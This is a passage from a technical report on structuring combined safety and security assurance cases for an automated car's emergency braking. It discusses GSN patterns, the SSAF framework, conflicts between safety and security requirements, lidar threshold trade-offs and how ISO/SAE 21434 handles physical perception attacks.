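- Goal K5: The measures that support K2, K3 and K4 do not undermine one another.

In the linked form, each team keeps its own case. GSN has an element for this purpose, the away goal, which repeats a goal that another part of the argument supports and names that part. For attack B, the safety case would contain:

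- Goal 3.1.2: False laser pulses do not lead to a request for hard braking.
- Goal 3.1.2a, supporting 3.1.2: The braking logic ignores any obstacle that only the lidar reports and that disappears within {time}.
- Away goal, supporting 3.1.2: Goal V2 of the security case.

The security case would contain:

- Goal V1: The braking function is acceptably secure against the attackers considered.
- Goal V2, supporting V1: An attacker at the roadside cannot keep a false obstacle in the lidar's data for as long as {time}.
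- Context of V2: the safety case's rating of ghost braking, ASIL D.
- Solution for V2: results of spoofing tests, open only to authorised assessors.

The two cases have to use the same value for {time}. If somebody publishes a technique that sustains a false obstacle for longer, V2 fails, and the safety engineers can follow the away goal to the claim that has lost its support. They also have to check {time} against Goal 2, since waiting could delay braking for a real pedestrian. K5 would require that check in the combined case, but the linked cases don't require it unless somebody adds a goal about how they affect each other.

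### Warg and Skoglund's pattern

Warg and Skoglund's pattern includes such a goal. They based it on what Taguchi and colleagues call a bi-directional reference pattern and extended it to cover any number of properties, which they call quality attributes, as well as bought-in components and the stages of development. In condensed form:

- Goal W1: {System} fulfils all its quality attributes.
- Goal W2 (one for each attribute): {System} achieves {attribute}, through risk analysis, suitable management, maintenance and independent review.
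- Goal W3 (one for each requirement that comes out of W2): The design implements {requirement} correctly, and tests confirm it.
- Goal W4 (one for each set of attributes that affect one another): The engineers have found the dependencies between {attributes} and turned them into requirements.
- Goal W5 (one for each bought-in component): The supplier's case for {component} holds in {system}.

W3 repeats at every level of the design, from the whole function down to individual hardware and software components, and the dependencies found under W4 follow the same levels. A dependency between a safety goal and a security goal therefore reappears as a dependency between two more detailed requirements, where an engineer can test it.

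W5 matters for the lidar because a supplier may develop a sensor before it has a customer and write its own case for an assumed use. If the supplier assumed that no other light source would imitate the sensor's pulses, its case can be sound and still fail to support Goal 3.1.2. The pattern links the two cases with a "contract", a short argument that the assumed use matches the real one.

The number of W4 goals can grow quickly as attributes are added. Safety and security form one combination, while five attributes form ten pairs, or 26 combinations if larger groups count too. Warg and Skoglund admit that this part can become unwieldy and that the whole approach needs good software tools.

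They tried the pattern on a satellite positioning unit for a highway autopilot. One safety goal was that automated driving may start only on roads certified for it. The matching security goal was protection against spoofing, because a false position could let the autopilot start on an uncertified road. This is fairly similar to attack B. They published only fragments of the argument and no test results, so the study shows that the notation can express such a dependency but provides little evidence on whether the pattern helps a team find one.

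The notation may also mislead readers. Warg and Skoglund, following an earlier European project, use the "InContextOf" arrow to show that a safety goal depends on a security goal. Someone who reads the arrow in its usual sense could think the safety goal still holds after the security goal has failed.

### The Safety-Security Assurance Framework

Warg and Skoglund prefer a few planned exchanges between the teams to one integrated process. They base this on their own experience and on work by Johnson and Kelly at the University of York, so the two sources are not independent support. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019) argue that unified methods have not been widely adopted because they ignore how the two fields work. Safety engineers value openness, while security engineers may legitimately keep things secret. A safety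 argument written for certification can show an attacker where a system is weak. Security teams are often small and can't attend every meeting. Several major security patches may arrive before one joint analysis is complete.

Their alternative is "independent co-assurance". Each team keeps its own methods, experts and documents, and the teams exchange specified information at agreed synchronisation points. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, a doctoral thesis, develops this into the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF). It has a five-step process for technical risk, shown here with the braking function:

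1. **Agree on goals, terms and synchronisation points.** The teams write a shared dictionary, which may keep separate definitions as long as everyone understands how they relate. "Likelihood" could mean a failure rate to one team and attack feasibility to the other. They might agree to meet after the hazard analysis, after the threat analysis and before each software release.
2. **Model each team's process.** Separately, each team lists its tasks and the information each task needs. The security team might find that it needs the ASIL of ghost braking before it can rate attack B. Each team records any gaps.
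3. **Model each team's argument.** Still separately, each team connects its results to its claims, so that a hazard list or a test report has a stated purpose.
4. **Link the results.** At a synchronisation point, the teams work out which items in one set of results affect items in the other. They might link "false pulses reach the lidar" in an attack tree to "lidar reports an obstacle that is not there" in a fault tree.
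5. **Update.** When something changes, the teams follow the links to see which claims it affects.

The fourth step is the core of the method. Johnson lists twelve kinds of link, most of them taken from existing methods. SAHARA, for instance, links vulnerabilities to hazards, and STPA-Sec links security conditions to safety requirements. One link runs the other way, from a safety effect to an attack, because an attacker may want a spectacular accident.

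Johnson's insulin pump example shows that an engineer can use a link to trace how new security weaknesses affect a safety claim. The safety case claims that the design deals adequately with excess insulin delivered on command. A fault tree supports this claim, and one of its events is a malicious command, which Johnson linked to an attack-defence tree. In October 2016, security researchers disclosed three weaknesses in the Animas OneTouch Ping pump: it sent unencrypted messages, paired weakly with its remote control and accepted replayed messages. These weaknesses add new routes to the malicious command in the attack-defence tree, and the link leads from there to the safety claim. Johnson did this analysis after the disclosure, so it does not show that a manufacturer using SSAF would have reacted sooner.

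### Interaction risks and the technical risk argument

An interaction risk starts in either safety or security and has consequences in the other. Attack B is an example. So is a firewall that blocks a stop command, even though no attacker is involved. Johnson insists that having both a good safety process and a good security process is not enough to deal with these risks. A carmaker needs somebody to integrate its safety and security arguments, just as it needs somebody to integrate its components.

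SSAF therefore adds a third argument beside the safety and security arguments. In outline:

- Goal R1: The teams manage the interaction risks between safety and security acceptably.
- Context of R1: the safety argument, the security argument and a definition of "acceptably".
- Assumption of R1: The log of interaction risks is sufficiently complete.
- Goal R2 (one for each interaction risk): The teams manage {interaction risk} acceptably.
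- Goal R3 (one for each requirement): {Requirement} for managing {interaction risk} holds at {level of the design}.
- Solution for R3: the model that links the two sets of results.

If safety takes precedence, R1 can cover only the risks that security poses to safety. For the braking function, R1 would then leave out any safety measure that makes the car easier to attack without endangering anyone.

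The solution under R3 is weak by itself. A link between an attack tree and a fault tree is evidence that the teams know how an attack could cause a hazard, but not that they have prevented it. For attack B, R3 would also need the spoofing tests. The assumption about the log is as important as the original braking argument's assumption that the analysts had found all credible hazards. Johnson acknowledges that the method deals mainly with "known unknowns" and cannot represent a weakness that nobody has discovered.

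There can also be many links. In a second pump study, Johnson labelled hazards and threats with properties such as timing, failure behaviour and use of resources, then linked items that shared a label. One threat had links to five hazards. Johnson suggests starting with the most severe. Johnson also found three interaction risks that were missing from the published guidance the study drew on. In one, a low battery, rated only a moderate hazard, gives attackers a reason to target many connected pumps at once.

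### The confidence argument

SSAF has a separate confidence argument for readers who accept every claim in the technical argument but still doubt the people who made it. It covers concepts, organisational structure, people, process and technology. Johnson collected more than 100 possible claims under these headings, each with typical conflicts and questions to ask.

Engineers attach these claims to particular points in the technical argument. For Goal V2 and its spoofing tests, they might claim that the testers knew enough about lasers, that their equipment matched what an attacker could buy, and that the safety team received the results before setting {time}. Johnson distinguishes primary factors, such as the testers' competence, which affect the argument directly, from secondary factors, such as cost or company culture, which act through the primary ones. For example, if a carmaker will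 not pay for a laser specialist, it cannot claim that one did the tests.

The process for this argument has seven phases. Five run alongside the technical steps. The other two come earlier, when directors set policy for the whole organisation and managers allocate people to a project. Keeping these matters out of the technical argument makes it shorter, but a reader then has to consult both arguments to learn how much the spoofing tests are worth.

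### How well the case studies test SSAF

Johnson evaluated parts of the framework in seven small studies:

| Case study | What happened | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's nuclear regulator | Twelve safety and security inspectors discussed gaps between their two sets of assessment principles | A workshop, with no system to assess |
| Code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) | Johnson sorted 611 public comments by SSAF's confidence factors | Johnson did all the sorting |
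| EULYNX, a European railway signalling project | Johnson found six synchronisation points | No security team took part |
| Investigation of cyber incidents | Johnson found seven synchronisation points | Nobody gave feedback on them |
| IEC 61508 and Common Criteria, general standards for safety and security | Johnson linked requirements that concern the same property, such as timing | The requirements came from standards, not a real design |
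| Self-operating infusion pump | An independent researcher linked attack paths to hazards | Johnson had trained the researcher |
| CERIUM, a framework for deceiving attackers | An independent researcher linked decoys to security principles | It had no safety side |

The workshop gave the most informative results. The safety inspectors were used to having a named person responsible for each safety case. In security, the person who carried out a plan was often not its author, and it was less clear who would answer for a failure. The inspectors mostly liked SSAF, particularly its regular points of contact, but thought it could burden small projects and depended on how well its users communicate.

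*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia, 2020) represents the links between the two general standards as a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of one thing depends on others. When a requirement in one field fails, analysts can use the network to see which requirements in the other field the failure affects. The links are fairly obvious, such as one between a maximum response time and time stamps. Johnson's thesis leaves subtler connections, such as the effect of confidentiality on timing, to further work.

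The thesis abstract calls the evaluation partial and reports "some utility". An ideal test would follow real industrial projects over time, or compare a team using SSAF with a team using a different method. Johnson had the resources for neither and claims only that there is a rational basis for expecting SSAF to produce arguments that hold up better when things change. That limited claim seems fair, because in most of the studies one person played both teams, so there was none of the negotiation between teams that the framework exists to support.

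In a talk the following year, *Rise of the Robots*, Johnson (2021) still listed three open questions: when to trigger synchronisation, when to stop analysing and how to make trade-offs. A carmaker adopting SSAF would need answers to all three.

### The 2025 guidance

*Through-Life Co-Assurance of System Safety & Cyber Security* (March 2025), by the Safety-Critical Systems Club's working group on security-informed safety, gives practitioners a framework for a "co-assurance case", a structured argument that covers safety and security from concept to disposal. It builds on the technical principles in the IET code of practice and uses SSAF to develop the argument. The group considered that existing documents offer principles, or require the two fields to interact, but give little help with structuring the joint argument.

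According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group* page, the guidance explains how to align safety and security work during a project so that each informs the other. The group's next document is to cover the evaluation of risks where the two fields meet, and the group is considering trade-offs and risks that emerge during operation. In mid-2025 its work on matching the two fields' terminology was on hold, so each project using a method that starts with an agreed dictionary will have to write its own.

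The guidance is a first issue, and the group has asked users how to improve it. Later that year, *Cyber Security Advisory* (November 2025), a UK government document, found no worked examples, in tools or in practice, of integrating safety and human factors with the government's "Secure by Design" approach. Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues have since presented a prototype for such integrated analysis in *Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors* (2026), with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

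### Choosing a structure

The argument for a combined case is that it shows how safety and security interact. An engineer who wants the car to brake only when both sensors agree has to justify the rule under K2 and K3 in the same document, so a reviewer can see that it helps one and harms the other. Bandur and colleagues merged their safety and security claims about coffee cups for this reason. Supporters of linked cases can answer that nobody has to compare two claims 80 pages apart just because they are in the same document, whereas an interaction log requires someone to be assigned that comparison.

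The log contains only what somebody thought to put in it, though, so it can omit an attack such as attack A. The safety team has tested its detector on ordinary pedestrians. The security team has analysed messages, software and keys, and has no entry for a printed pattern. When they meet, neither team has a relevant finding to share, so the two cases are consistent but neither covers the attack. One team working from a single list of hazards would be more likely to ask who might want the car to miss a pedestrian. SSAF does not rule out asking that question at a synchronisation point, but the teams have to plan to do more there than exchange finished results.

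Confidentiality is a reason to keep the cases separate. With an away goal, a safety assessor can see that V2 supports Goal 3.1.2 without learning which pulses the testers tried. But the assessor then has to trust a claim without seeing its evidence, and {time} means little to someone who does not know what lasers the testers used, or from what distance. *Co assuring Security and Safety during software Development* (Vankeirsbilck) lists the principles of the IET code, which asks organisations to be open while keeping "appropriate confidentiality", but this principle does not explain how to do both. A reasonable compromise is to let at least one safety assessor read the restricted tests.

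Separate cases also let the security team respond to a new vulnerability without reopening the whole safety case. But a patch to the lidar's software could change how long a false obstacle persists, and the safety case would still give the old {time} until somebody updated it. A combined case can go out of date in the same way, but its owners have to at least revisit the safety argument before they release a new version of the case.

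None of these studies compares teams that used different structures on the same system, so the choice depends on judgement. For a carmaker, two linked cases seem better, because the standards already require both and the safety and security specialists work in different departments. The specialists should still do the hazard analysis together, because an attack missed at that stage can't be linked to the safety case later. A small group building one prototype, like the TIGARS team with its golf cart, would probably gain little from splitting its argument.

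## Conflicts between safety and security requirements

Some security measures will make a car less safe, and some safety measures will make it easier to attack, whichever structure the carmaker chooses for its cases. In the combined braking case, Goal K5 is the claim that the two sets of measures do not undermine one another. To support that claim, engineers have to look for measures that conflict.

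### How the conflicts arise

Some conflicts concern what a system does when it fails. BSI gives the example of a lock that stays locked after a failure. The lock is fail-secure, because an intruder cannot get in, but not fail-safe, because people inside cannot escape from a fire. The braking function would pose the same problem if its software failed a signature check when the car started. Refusing to run the software would keep out an altered program but also leave the driver without emergency braking, perhaps because of a single corrupted bit.

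Authentication takes time, which can delay emergency braking. At 60 km/h, a car travels another 0.8 metres during a 50-millisecond delay. Many cars send control messages over a CAN bus, a shared network whose packets hold only 8 bytes of data. A common type of digital signature is 64 bytes long, so signing one packet would require eight more. BSI considers signing every packet infeasible, but accepts a security protocol for large transfers such as new firmware. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* (Menon and Vidalis, 2022) describes a subtler timing problem. Attackers can learn secrets from how long some encryption algorithms take, and adding random delays is one defence. But safety engineers have to establish the longest time a computation can take, and random delays make this harder.

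Urgent patches conflict with the need to re-approve changed software. In *Security for safety-critical control rooms*, Flachberger and Gerstinger (2019) describe operators who must either run uncertified software or leave out a critical security patch. BSI advises companies to have enough people available to update the safety case, to avoid delaying patches unnecessarily. This shortens the delay but cannot remove it. For example, if a patch makes the lidar reject false pulses, somebody still has to test whether it also rejects reflections from real pedestrians.

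Safety engineers usually publicise hazards so that others can act, for instance by grounding an aircraft, whereas security engineers tend to keep a vulnerability secret until they have a solution. Attack A brings these practices into conflict, because other carmakers may use the same detector and need a warning, but anyone could print a published pattern. One compromise is to publish the attack's effect and give the pattern only to those who can fix the detector. Aviation has similar difficulties, and organisations told EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, that sharing intelligence can be a barrier.

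A firewall can block a message that safety depends on. Dantas and Nigam (2022) explain in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* that the danger depends on where engineers put the firewall. The same firewall may be harmless on a channel that carries no safety-relevant information. Intrusion detectors raise a similar concern because they flag unusual traffic. A detector tuned on ordinary driving might mistake a genuine burst of emergency brake requests for an attack.

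### Which requirement takes priority

An annex to the 2018 edition of PAS 11281 plots safety risk against security threat level. BSI adapted the diagram from the aircraft gateway study by Netkachova and colleagues. It has four zones:

| Safety risk | Threat level | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | One policy can satisfy both fields fairly easily |
| Low | High | Security dominates, for example by restricting access. The safety analysis must show that the restrictions are acceptably safe |
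| High | Low | Safety dominates, and engineers may relax the security policy. The security analysis must show that other measures deal with the threats in the meantime |
| High | High | Very uncertain. The system may need special capabilities, such as a manual override of the security policy |

The diagram suits an aircraft better than a car. Airlines may receive warnings that the threat level has risen, but a car has no obvious way to measure it. An attacker can also move the car into the last zone by waiting until pedestrians are nearby. A manual override is of little use there, because a driver has almost no time to react to ghost braking.

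The annex adds that engineers must not dilute safety responsibilities and requirements, even though security adds complexity. For the lock, this presumably means letting people out. The rule is less helpful when both options endanger somebody, and BSI acknowledges that it does not answer the question "safe for whom?"

Safety and security requirements can conflict in a car that automatically calls the emergency services after a crash. If the system calls at the slightest sign of a collision, the occupants are most likely to get help. But an attacker could then more easily flood the emergency service with false calls, and other people would wait longer. The service could block suspicious callers, but it might then reject a genuine call. BSI recommends considering resilience, including fall-back modes and recovery plans, but does not specify how many false calls are worth accepting to avoid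 missing a real one.

### Stopping when the sensors disagree

If an automated vehicle stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can easily stop it, but if it ignores doubtful detections, it may hit a real obstacle. Menon and Vidalis note that security staff may respond to a network intrusion by shutting down the compromised system, whereas safety-critical systems typically rely on losing their functions gradually. BSI warns that an intrusion detector must raise the alarm without disabling a vehicle that could be travelling at speed.

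The difficult case for the braking function is an obstacle that the lidar reports and the camera does not. Suppose the car brakes for it only if the lidar evidence passes an acceptance threshold. The following figures are illustrative. In one year, a fleet of cars meets 1,000 real obstacles that only the lidar reports.

| Threshold | Real obstacles missed | False stops from stray reflections | False stops per 1,000 attempts at attack B |
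|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Medium | 40 | 400 | 700 |
| High | 150 | 50 | 300 |
| Camera must agree | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that half of the missed obstacles and 2% of the false stops lead to a serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries is then:

| Threshold | No attacks | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 63 | 225 | 1,845 |
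| Medium | 28 | 42 | 168 | 1,428 |
| High | 76 | 82 | 136 | 676 |
| Camera must agree | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The best threshold rises with the number of attacks. The medium setting is safest up to 6,000 attempts a year, and the high setting is safer beyond that. Engineers can measure the values in the first two columns of the first table through tests, but nobody can reliably predict how many people will attempt attack B.

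The result also depends on how attackers behave. If they wait until another car is close behind, a false stop might cause a serious injury 20% of the time instead of 2%. The high setting then becomes safer after only 600 attempts. But if they learn to produce pulses that work equally well at the low, medium and high settings, raising the threshold to high prevents no attacks and only makes the car miss more real obstacles.

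Attack A favours a lower threshold, because it increases the number of pedestrians whom only the lidar detects. A carmaker that raises the threshold to avoid false stops therefore makes attack A more dangerous. If attack A doubled the number of these pedestrians to 2,000, the medium setting would remain the safest up to almost 13,000 attempts at attack B.

The calculation treats all injuries alike, although missed obstacles mostly harm pedestrians and false stops mostly harm people in the car and in the traffic behind it. The rule against diluting safety doesn't determine which choice to make because the choice affects both groups' safety.

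The car could avoid an all-or-nothing choice by braking gently for an unconfirmed obstacle and braking hard only once it has better evidence. At 60 km/h, one second of gentle braking at 2 m/s² followed by hard braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in about 29 metres, compared with 34 metres if it doesn't brake during that first second. Following drivers can cope with gentle braking much more easily, though an attacker could still use it to slow traffic.

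### Finding conflicts before the design is finished

Of the 68 methods for combining safety and security work reviewed in *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems*, 49 do not address conflict resolution, 16 do and three do so partially. The review finds that a single analysis covering both fields tends to generate fewer conflicts than two linked analyses. However, it also warns that a single analysis can leave risks unnoticed, so engineers may have found fewer of the conflicts that exist.

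Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, in *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, explore how requirements for automotive brakes interact, starting from the results of HARA and TARA. The requirements that come out of the two procedures may interact badly. A simple way to check is to put the safety requirements in the rows of a table and the security requirements in the columns. For the braking function, part of the table might look like this:

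| | Authenticate brake requests | Block unusual network traffic | Brake only if the camera confirms the lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in time for a pedestrian | Conflict: adds delay | Conflict: may block a genuine request | Conflict: misses pedestrians whom only the lidar detects |
| Do not brake on a clear road | Support: rejects forged requests | Support: stops some forged requests | Support: defeats attack B alone |
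| Assess every software change before release | Possible conflict: an urgent fix may have to wait | Conflict: the filter needs frequent updates | No direct interaction |

Recording where safety and security requirements support each other, as well as where they conflict, helps engineers avoid removing a measure that both fields need. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, finds that researchers concentrate on harmful interactions and scarcely analyse beneficial ones. Researchers also study how security affects safety much more often than the reverse.

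### Checking architecture patterns automatically

Dantas and Nigam's tool, SafSecPat, automatically finds some conflicts between architecture patterns, which are standard designs such as a firewall or a processor with a backup. The description of each security pattern includes its side effects on safety, and vice versa. For example, the firewall entry includes the fault of blocking legitimate messages, and the backup system entry includes the threat of an intruder disabling its fault detector.

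Engineers describe their system as a set of logical facts, such as which computer runs each component and which hardware outsiders can access. Software called a solver then applies rules to these facts:

1. It turns each failure from the safety analysis into a potential threat. A wrong output becomes a threat to integrity, and a lost output a threat to availability.
2. It traces which computers and networks an intruder could reach from the accessible hardware. A potential threat becomes an actual one if such a path exists.
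3. It recommends safety patterns for the failures and security patterns for the threats.
4. It adds the new faults and threats that these patterns introduce and checks whether the new faults could lead to a known hazard.

Dantas and Nigam tried the tool on the headlamp example from ISO/SAE 21434. It recommended a firewall between the gateway and the network that carries the headlamp commands. A faulty firewall might block a software update, but the headlamps would probably still work because they do not depend on anything outside that network. The tool also recommended a backup for the unit that passes on the driver's commands. An intruder could reach the backup's fault detectors over the network, but the same firewall could reduce that threat.

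The tool took about ten minutes to compute all the solutions for an industrial automotive system with eight faults. Safety and security engineers then have to judge the side effects themselves. If they add another pattern to address them, the tool finds further side effects, and the engineers repeat the analysis until they agree.

The results depend on the facts that the engineers supply. In the headlamp study, the text gives one hazard an exposure grade of E3, which leads to ASIL C, but the program has E4, which would lead to ASIL D. The list of accessible hardware matters just as much. It contains the diagnostic connector, the mobile connection and Bluetooth, but not the camera, so the tool derived that an intruder could not reach the monitor that checks the camera. Adding the camera to the list would not represent attack A properly either, because the rules would then also let the attacker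 send messages from the camera's computer, which a printed pattern does not make possible.

Gil Dantas's doctoral thesis, *Enabling the Automation of Safety and Security Co-Analysis through Lightweight Semantics* (2024), extends the method to results from STPA and to message authentication. The rules cover the case where a faulty signature check blocks safety-relevant information. But they are limited to wrong and lost outputs, and Gil Dantas leaves other types of failure to future work. The tool would therefore not warn engineers about a signature check that works correctly but makes the brake request arrive too late.

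### Settling a conflict and recording why

Menon and Vidalis suggest using defence in depth to settle conflicts. Engineers choose the measure that one field prefers, then add another layer of protection to reduce the risk this creates in the other. For example, they could leave brake requests unsigned to avoid the delay that signing adds, then separate the brake network from the entertainment system. A one-way gateway would let the entertainment system receive the car's speed but not send commands to the brakes. Menon and Vidalis had not yet tested the approach in a case study.

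Where no extra layer is good enough, *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) recommends making a decision based on agreed priorities and assessed risk, and recording the reasons. One claim in the aircraft gateway case is that the engineers understand how safety requirements and security policies interact, and that the trade-offs are satisfactory. The supporting evidence includes a report on the interactions and a document recording the trade-off analysis and decisions.

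The braking case could have a similar argument:

- Goal X1: The engineers understand how the safety and security requirements interact, and the trade-offs are acceptable.
- Goal X2, supporting X1: The engineers have found all important interactions.
- Solution for X2: the interaction table and a review by both teams.
- Goal X3, supporting X1: The medium threshold for unconfirmed lidar obstacles is acceptable for pedestrians and for following traffic.
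- Assumption of X3: Attackers make fewer than 600 attempts at attack B a year across the fleet.
- Solution for X3: test results for each threshold, the injury calculation, and the names of those who accepted the remaining risk.

Writing down the assumption makes the decision easier to revisit. If workshops start to report many unexplained stops, the engineers can see which choice to reconsider. Without the record, they might know only that somebody chose the medium setting.

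### The British defence exemplar of 2025

*Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025), the UK government advisory that found no worked examples of integrated analysis, also describes an attempt to produce one. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) paid a supplier to build a prototype tool and try it on a case that Dstl had written. The supplier extended CAIRIS, an open-source platform for security requirements, with support for hazards, failures and the ways people make mistakes.

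The case concerned a phone plug-in for tracking drones that deliver ammunition, batteries and medicine to troops. The unacceptable losses were death or injury, loss of a drone, and disclosure of information about ammunition deliveries. In about a week, the supplier produced a document with 10 key user requirements, 16 other user requirements, 23 human factors and safety requirements, and 8 security requirements. Dstl compared it with a list of matters it had expected the requirements to cover. Coverage was 100% for organisation, 69% for equipment, about half for most other areas and zero for military doctrine.

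Several requirements concerned the drone instead of the plug-in. One called for the drone to detect false satellite positioning signals, a sensible defence that a phone plug-in cannot provide. Others specified a solution too early, such as a particular type of encryption when users only needed secure communication. The experts sometimes understood "risk" differently. One engineer worked elsewhere without access to the tool, and some failures listed in the finished document did not match those in the system model.

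The advisory makes five recommendations:

- Pass requirements that fall outside a project's scope to the wider team or organisation.
- When a requirement specifies a solution too early, use it as an occasion for specialists and users to discuss the underlying problem.
- Keep the links between requirements and analyses consistent in the software and in printed documents.
- State what skills people need to carry out the process or use its results.
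- Build first-line assurance, meaning a project team's checks on its own work, into the tools and methods.

The first recommendation would also help with attack B. A team working on the braking logic may find that the best defence is a change to the lidar, which only the supplier can make. If nobody passes the requirement on, it may be lost when the project ends.

Despite its title, the advisory is more useful on cooperation between specialists than on resolving conflicts between particular requirements. It does not report a pairwise comparison of the 23 human-factors and safety requirements with the 8 security requirements, which would have meant checking 184 pairs. One requirement was to wipe sensitive data automatically if someone captured or tampered with the equipment. A false alarm could presumably leave troops unable to track a delivery of medicine, but the advisory discusses this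 requirement only as out of scope.

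## Physical perception attacks and the asset model of ISO/SAE 21434

Engineers can compare braking thresholds against attacks A and B only if both are already on their list of attacks. Car companies normally get that list from TARA, the procedure in ISO/SAE 21434. Whether a team following it would list either attack depends on what the team counts as part of the system and what it thinks is worth protecting.

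### The procedure step by step

Analysts begin by defining the item, which ISO/SAE describes as the component or set of components that implements a function at vehicle level. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, the definition gives the item's boundary, its functions, a preliminary architecture and any assumptions about security. For the braking function, the item would contain the camera, the lidar, the computer that runs the detector and the braking logic, the brake controller and the network between them. The analysis then has seven steps:

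1. Identify assets and damage scenarios. Analysts pair each asset with a property, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability, and ask what harm would follow from losing it.
2. Identify threat scenarios, meaning what could cause that loss.
3. Rate the impact of each damage scenario from negligible to severe, separately for safety, financial, operational and privacy damage.
4. Find the attack paths that lead to each threat scenario.
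5. Rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, analysts can use the highest rating.
6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. A company that shares a risk, or retains it because of some assumption, records its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim".

The steps are easy to fill in when the attack goes through the car's network. Ponsard, Ramon and Deprez, in *Goal and Threat Modelling for Driving Automotive Cybersecurity Risk Analysis*, apply a draft of the procedure to the standard's headlamp example, where the remedy for the forged message is an integrity check. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* has a similar example for brakes, in which a forged message causes full braking at high speed and a collision. That is the same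 harm as in attack B, but the other entries differ:

| Step | Forged brake message | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The message to the brakes | Unclear | The lidar's data, perhaps |
| Property lost | Integrity | None, as far as the image is concerned | Integrity, loosely |
| Damage scenario | Collision after hard braking | The car hits a pedestrian | Collision after hard braking |
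| Threat scenario | Somebody forges the message | Somebody shows the camera a pattern | Somebody sends the lidar false pulses |
| Attack path | Outside connection, gateway, internal network | From the roadside to the lens | From the roadside to the lidar's optics |
| Usual remedy | Check who sent the message | None of the usual controls | None of the usual controls |

### Where the attacks drop out

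The standard's damage scenarios can cover harm to pedestrians, since it counts them as road users. However, it defines the item as electronic equipment and software in the vehicle, while a printed pattern beside a pedestrian belongs to what it calls the operational environment. In attack A, the pattern is the only thing the attacker changes, so an analyst who lists assets from the car's architecture will list nothing that the attacker has touched.

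Attack B comes a little closer to fitting the asset model, because the false distances travel through the car as data. But the lidar did send them and nobody altered them on the way, so a check on the sender would pass, and an analyst looking for forged messages would find none.

The attack paths are also easy to miss. Analysts often look for entry points, such as the diagnostic connector or the mobile connection, but neither attacker breaks into the system. Others start from known software vulnerabilities, but in both attacks the software runs as designed, so there may be no coding error to find.

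However, the standard's definitions require none of these things. It defines an attack path as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", which does not mention access or messages. A weakness can be a "defect or characteristic" that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a detector's sensitivity to certain patterns is surely a characteristic. The scope also includes the interfaces of a vehicle's electronic systems, and a lens could count as an interface. Analysts therefore miss the attacks mainly because of how they apply the standard and which examples they learn from. The definitions can include both attacks but are too broad to prompt anyone to think of them. STPA-Sec is better at prompting this because its control loop includes the road.

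### What ISO 21448 and UN Regulation 155 cover

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats but covers the weakness behind attack A. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, list it among the standards that address hazards from the limits of sensors and machine learning. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian standing beside a brightly patterned advertisement. ISO 21448 covers the miss if the advertiser meant no harm, but not if somebody designed the pattern to cause it. A team following the standard could therefore study the weakness thoroughly without considering the attack. Pavlitska and colleagues find more direct coverage in ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which addresses lack of robustness, and in the American standard UL 4600, which explicitly names adversarial vulnerabilities.

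UN Regulation 155 has a list of threats that manufacturers must consider. In the consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), four entries come close to the two attacks:

| Entry | Threat | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Spoofing of messages by impersonation | No | No |
| 6.1 | Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Loosely | Loosely |
| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Doubtful | Yes |
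| 32.1 | Manipulation of the information that a sensor collects | Arguably | Yes |

The example under 32.1 is using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. This is close to attack B, because the sensor correctly measures a magnetic field that the attacker supplies. Attack A fits 32.1 if "information" includes the scene in front of the camera, but not if it means only the camera's measurements, which are accurate. The headings could mislead an engineer about both entries, because 16.3 is under external connectivity, which suggests radio links, and 32.1 is under physical manipulation of systems, which suggests hardware tampering.

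Manufacturers must also consider "other relevant threats" beyond those listed, and the approval authority must refuse a vehicle type if the manufacturer did not consider all the risks related to the listed threats. A carmaker would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring attack B. Ignoring attack A would be easier to justify, but still difficult, because researchers had demonstrated similar attacks on a commercial system by 2019.

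The prescribed remedies fit physical perception attacks less well than the listed threats do. For entries 4.1 and 6.1, the vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, which is impossible for light from a pedestrian. Regulators have already argued over false satellite navigation signals, a milder problem because satellite operators could one day sign their signals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert told a UN working party in 2023 that cryptographic authentication might be a good defence against such signals, but should not appear as an example before carmakers had deployed it widely. The British expert replied that the regulation did not mandate any technology.

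### Naming the scene as an asset

One reply is that analysts can close the gap by listing the integrity of the perceived scene as an asset and each sensor's field of view as an interface. The idea has a precedent in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2018), which criticised existing attacker models for concentrating too much on networks or on sensors, and proposed one that included attacks on the vehicle's surroundings.

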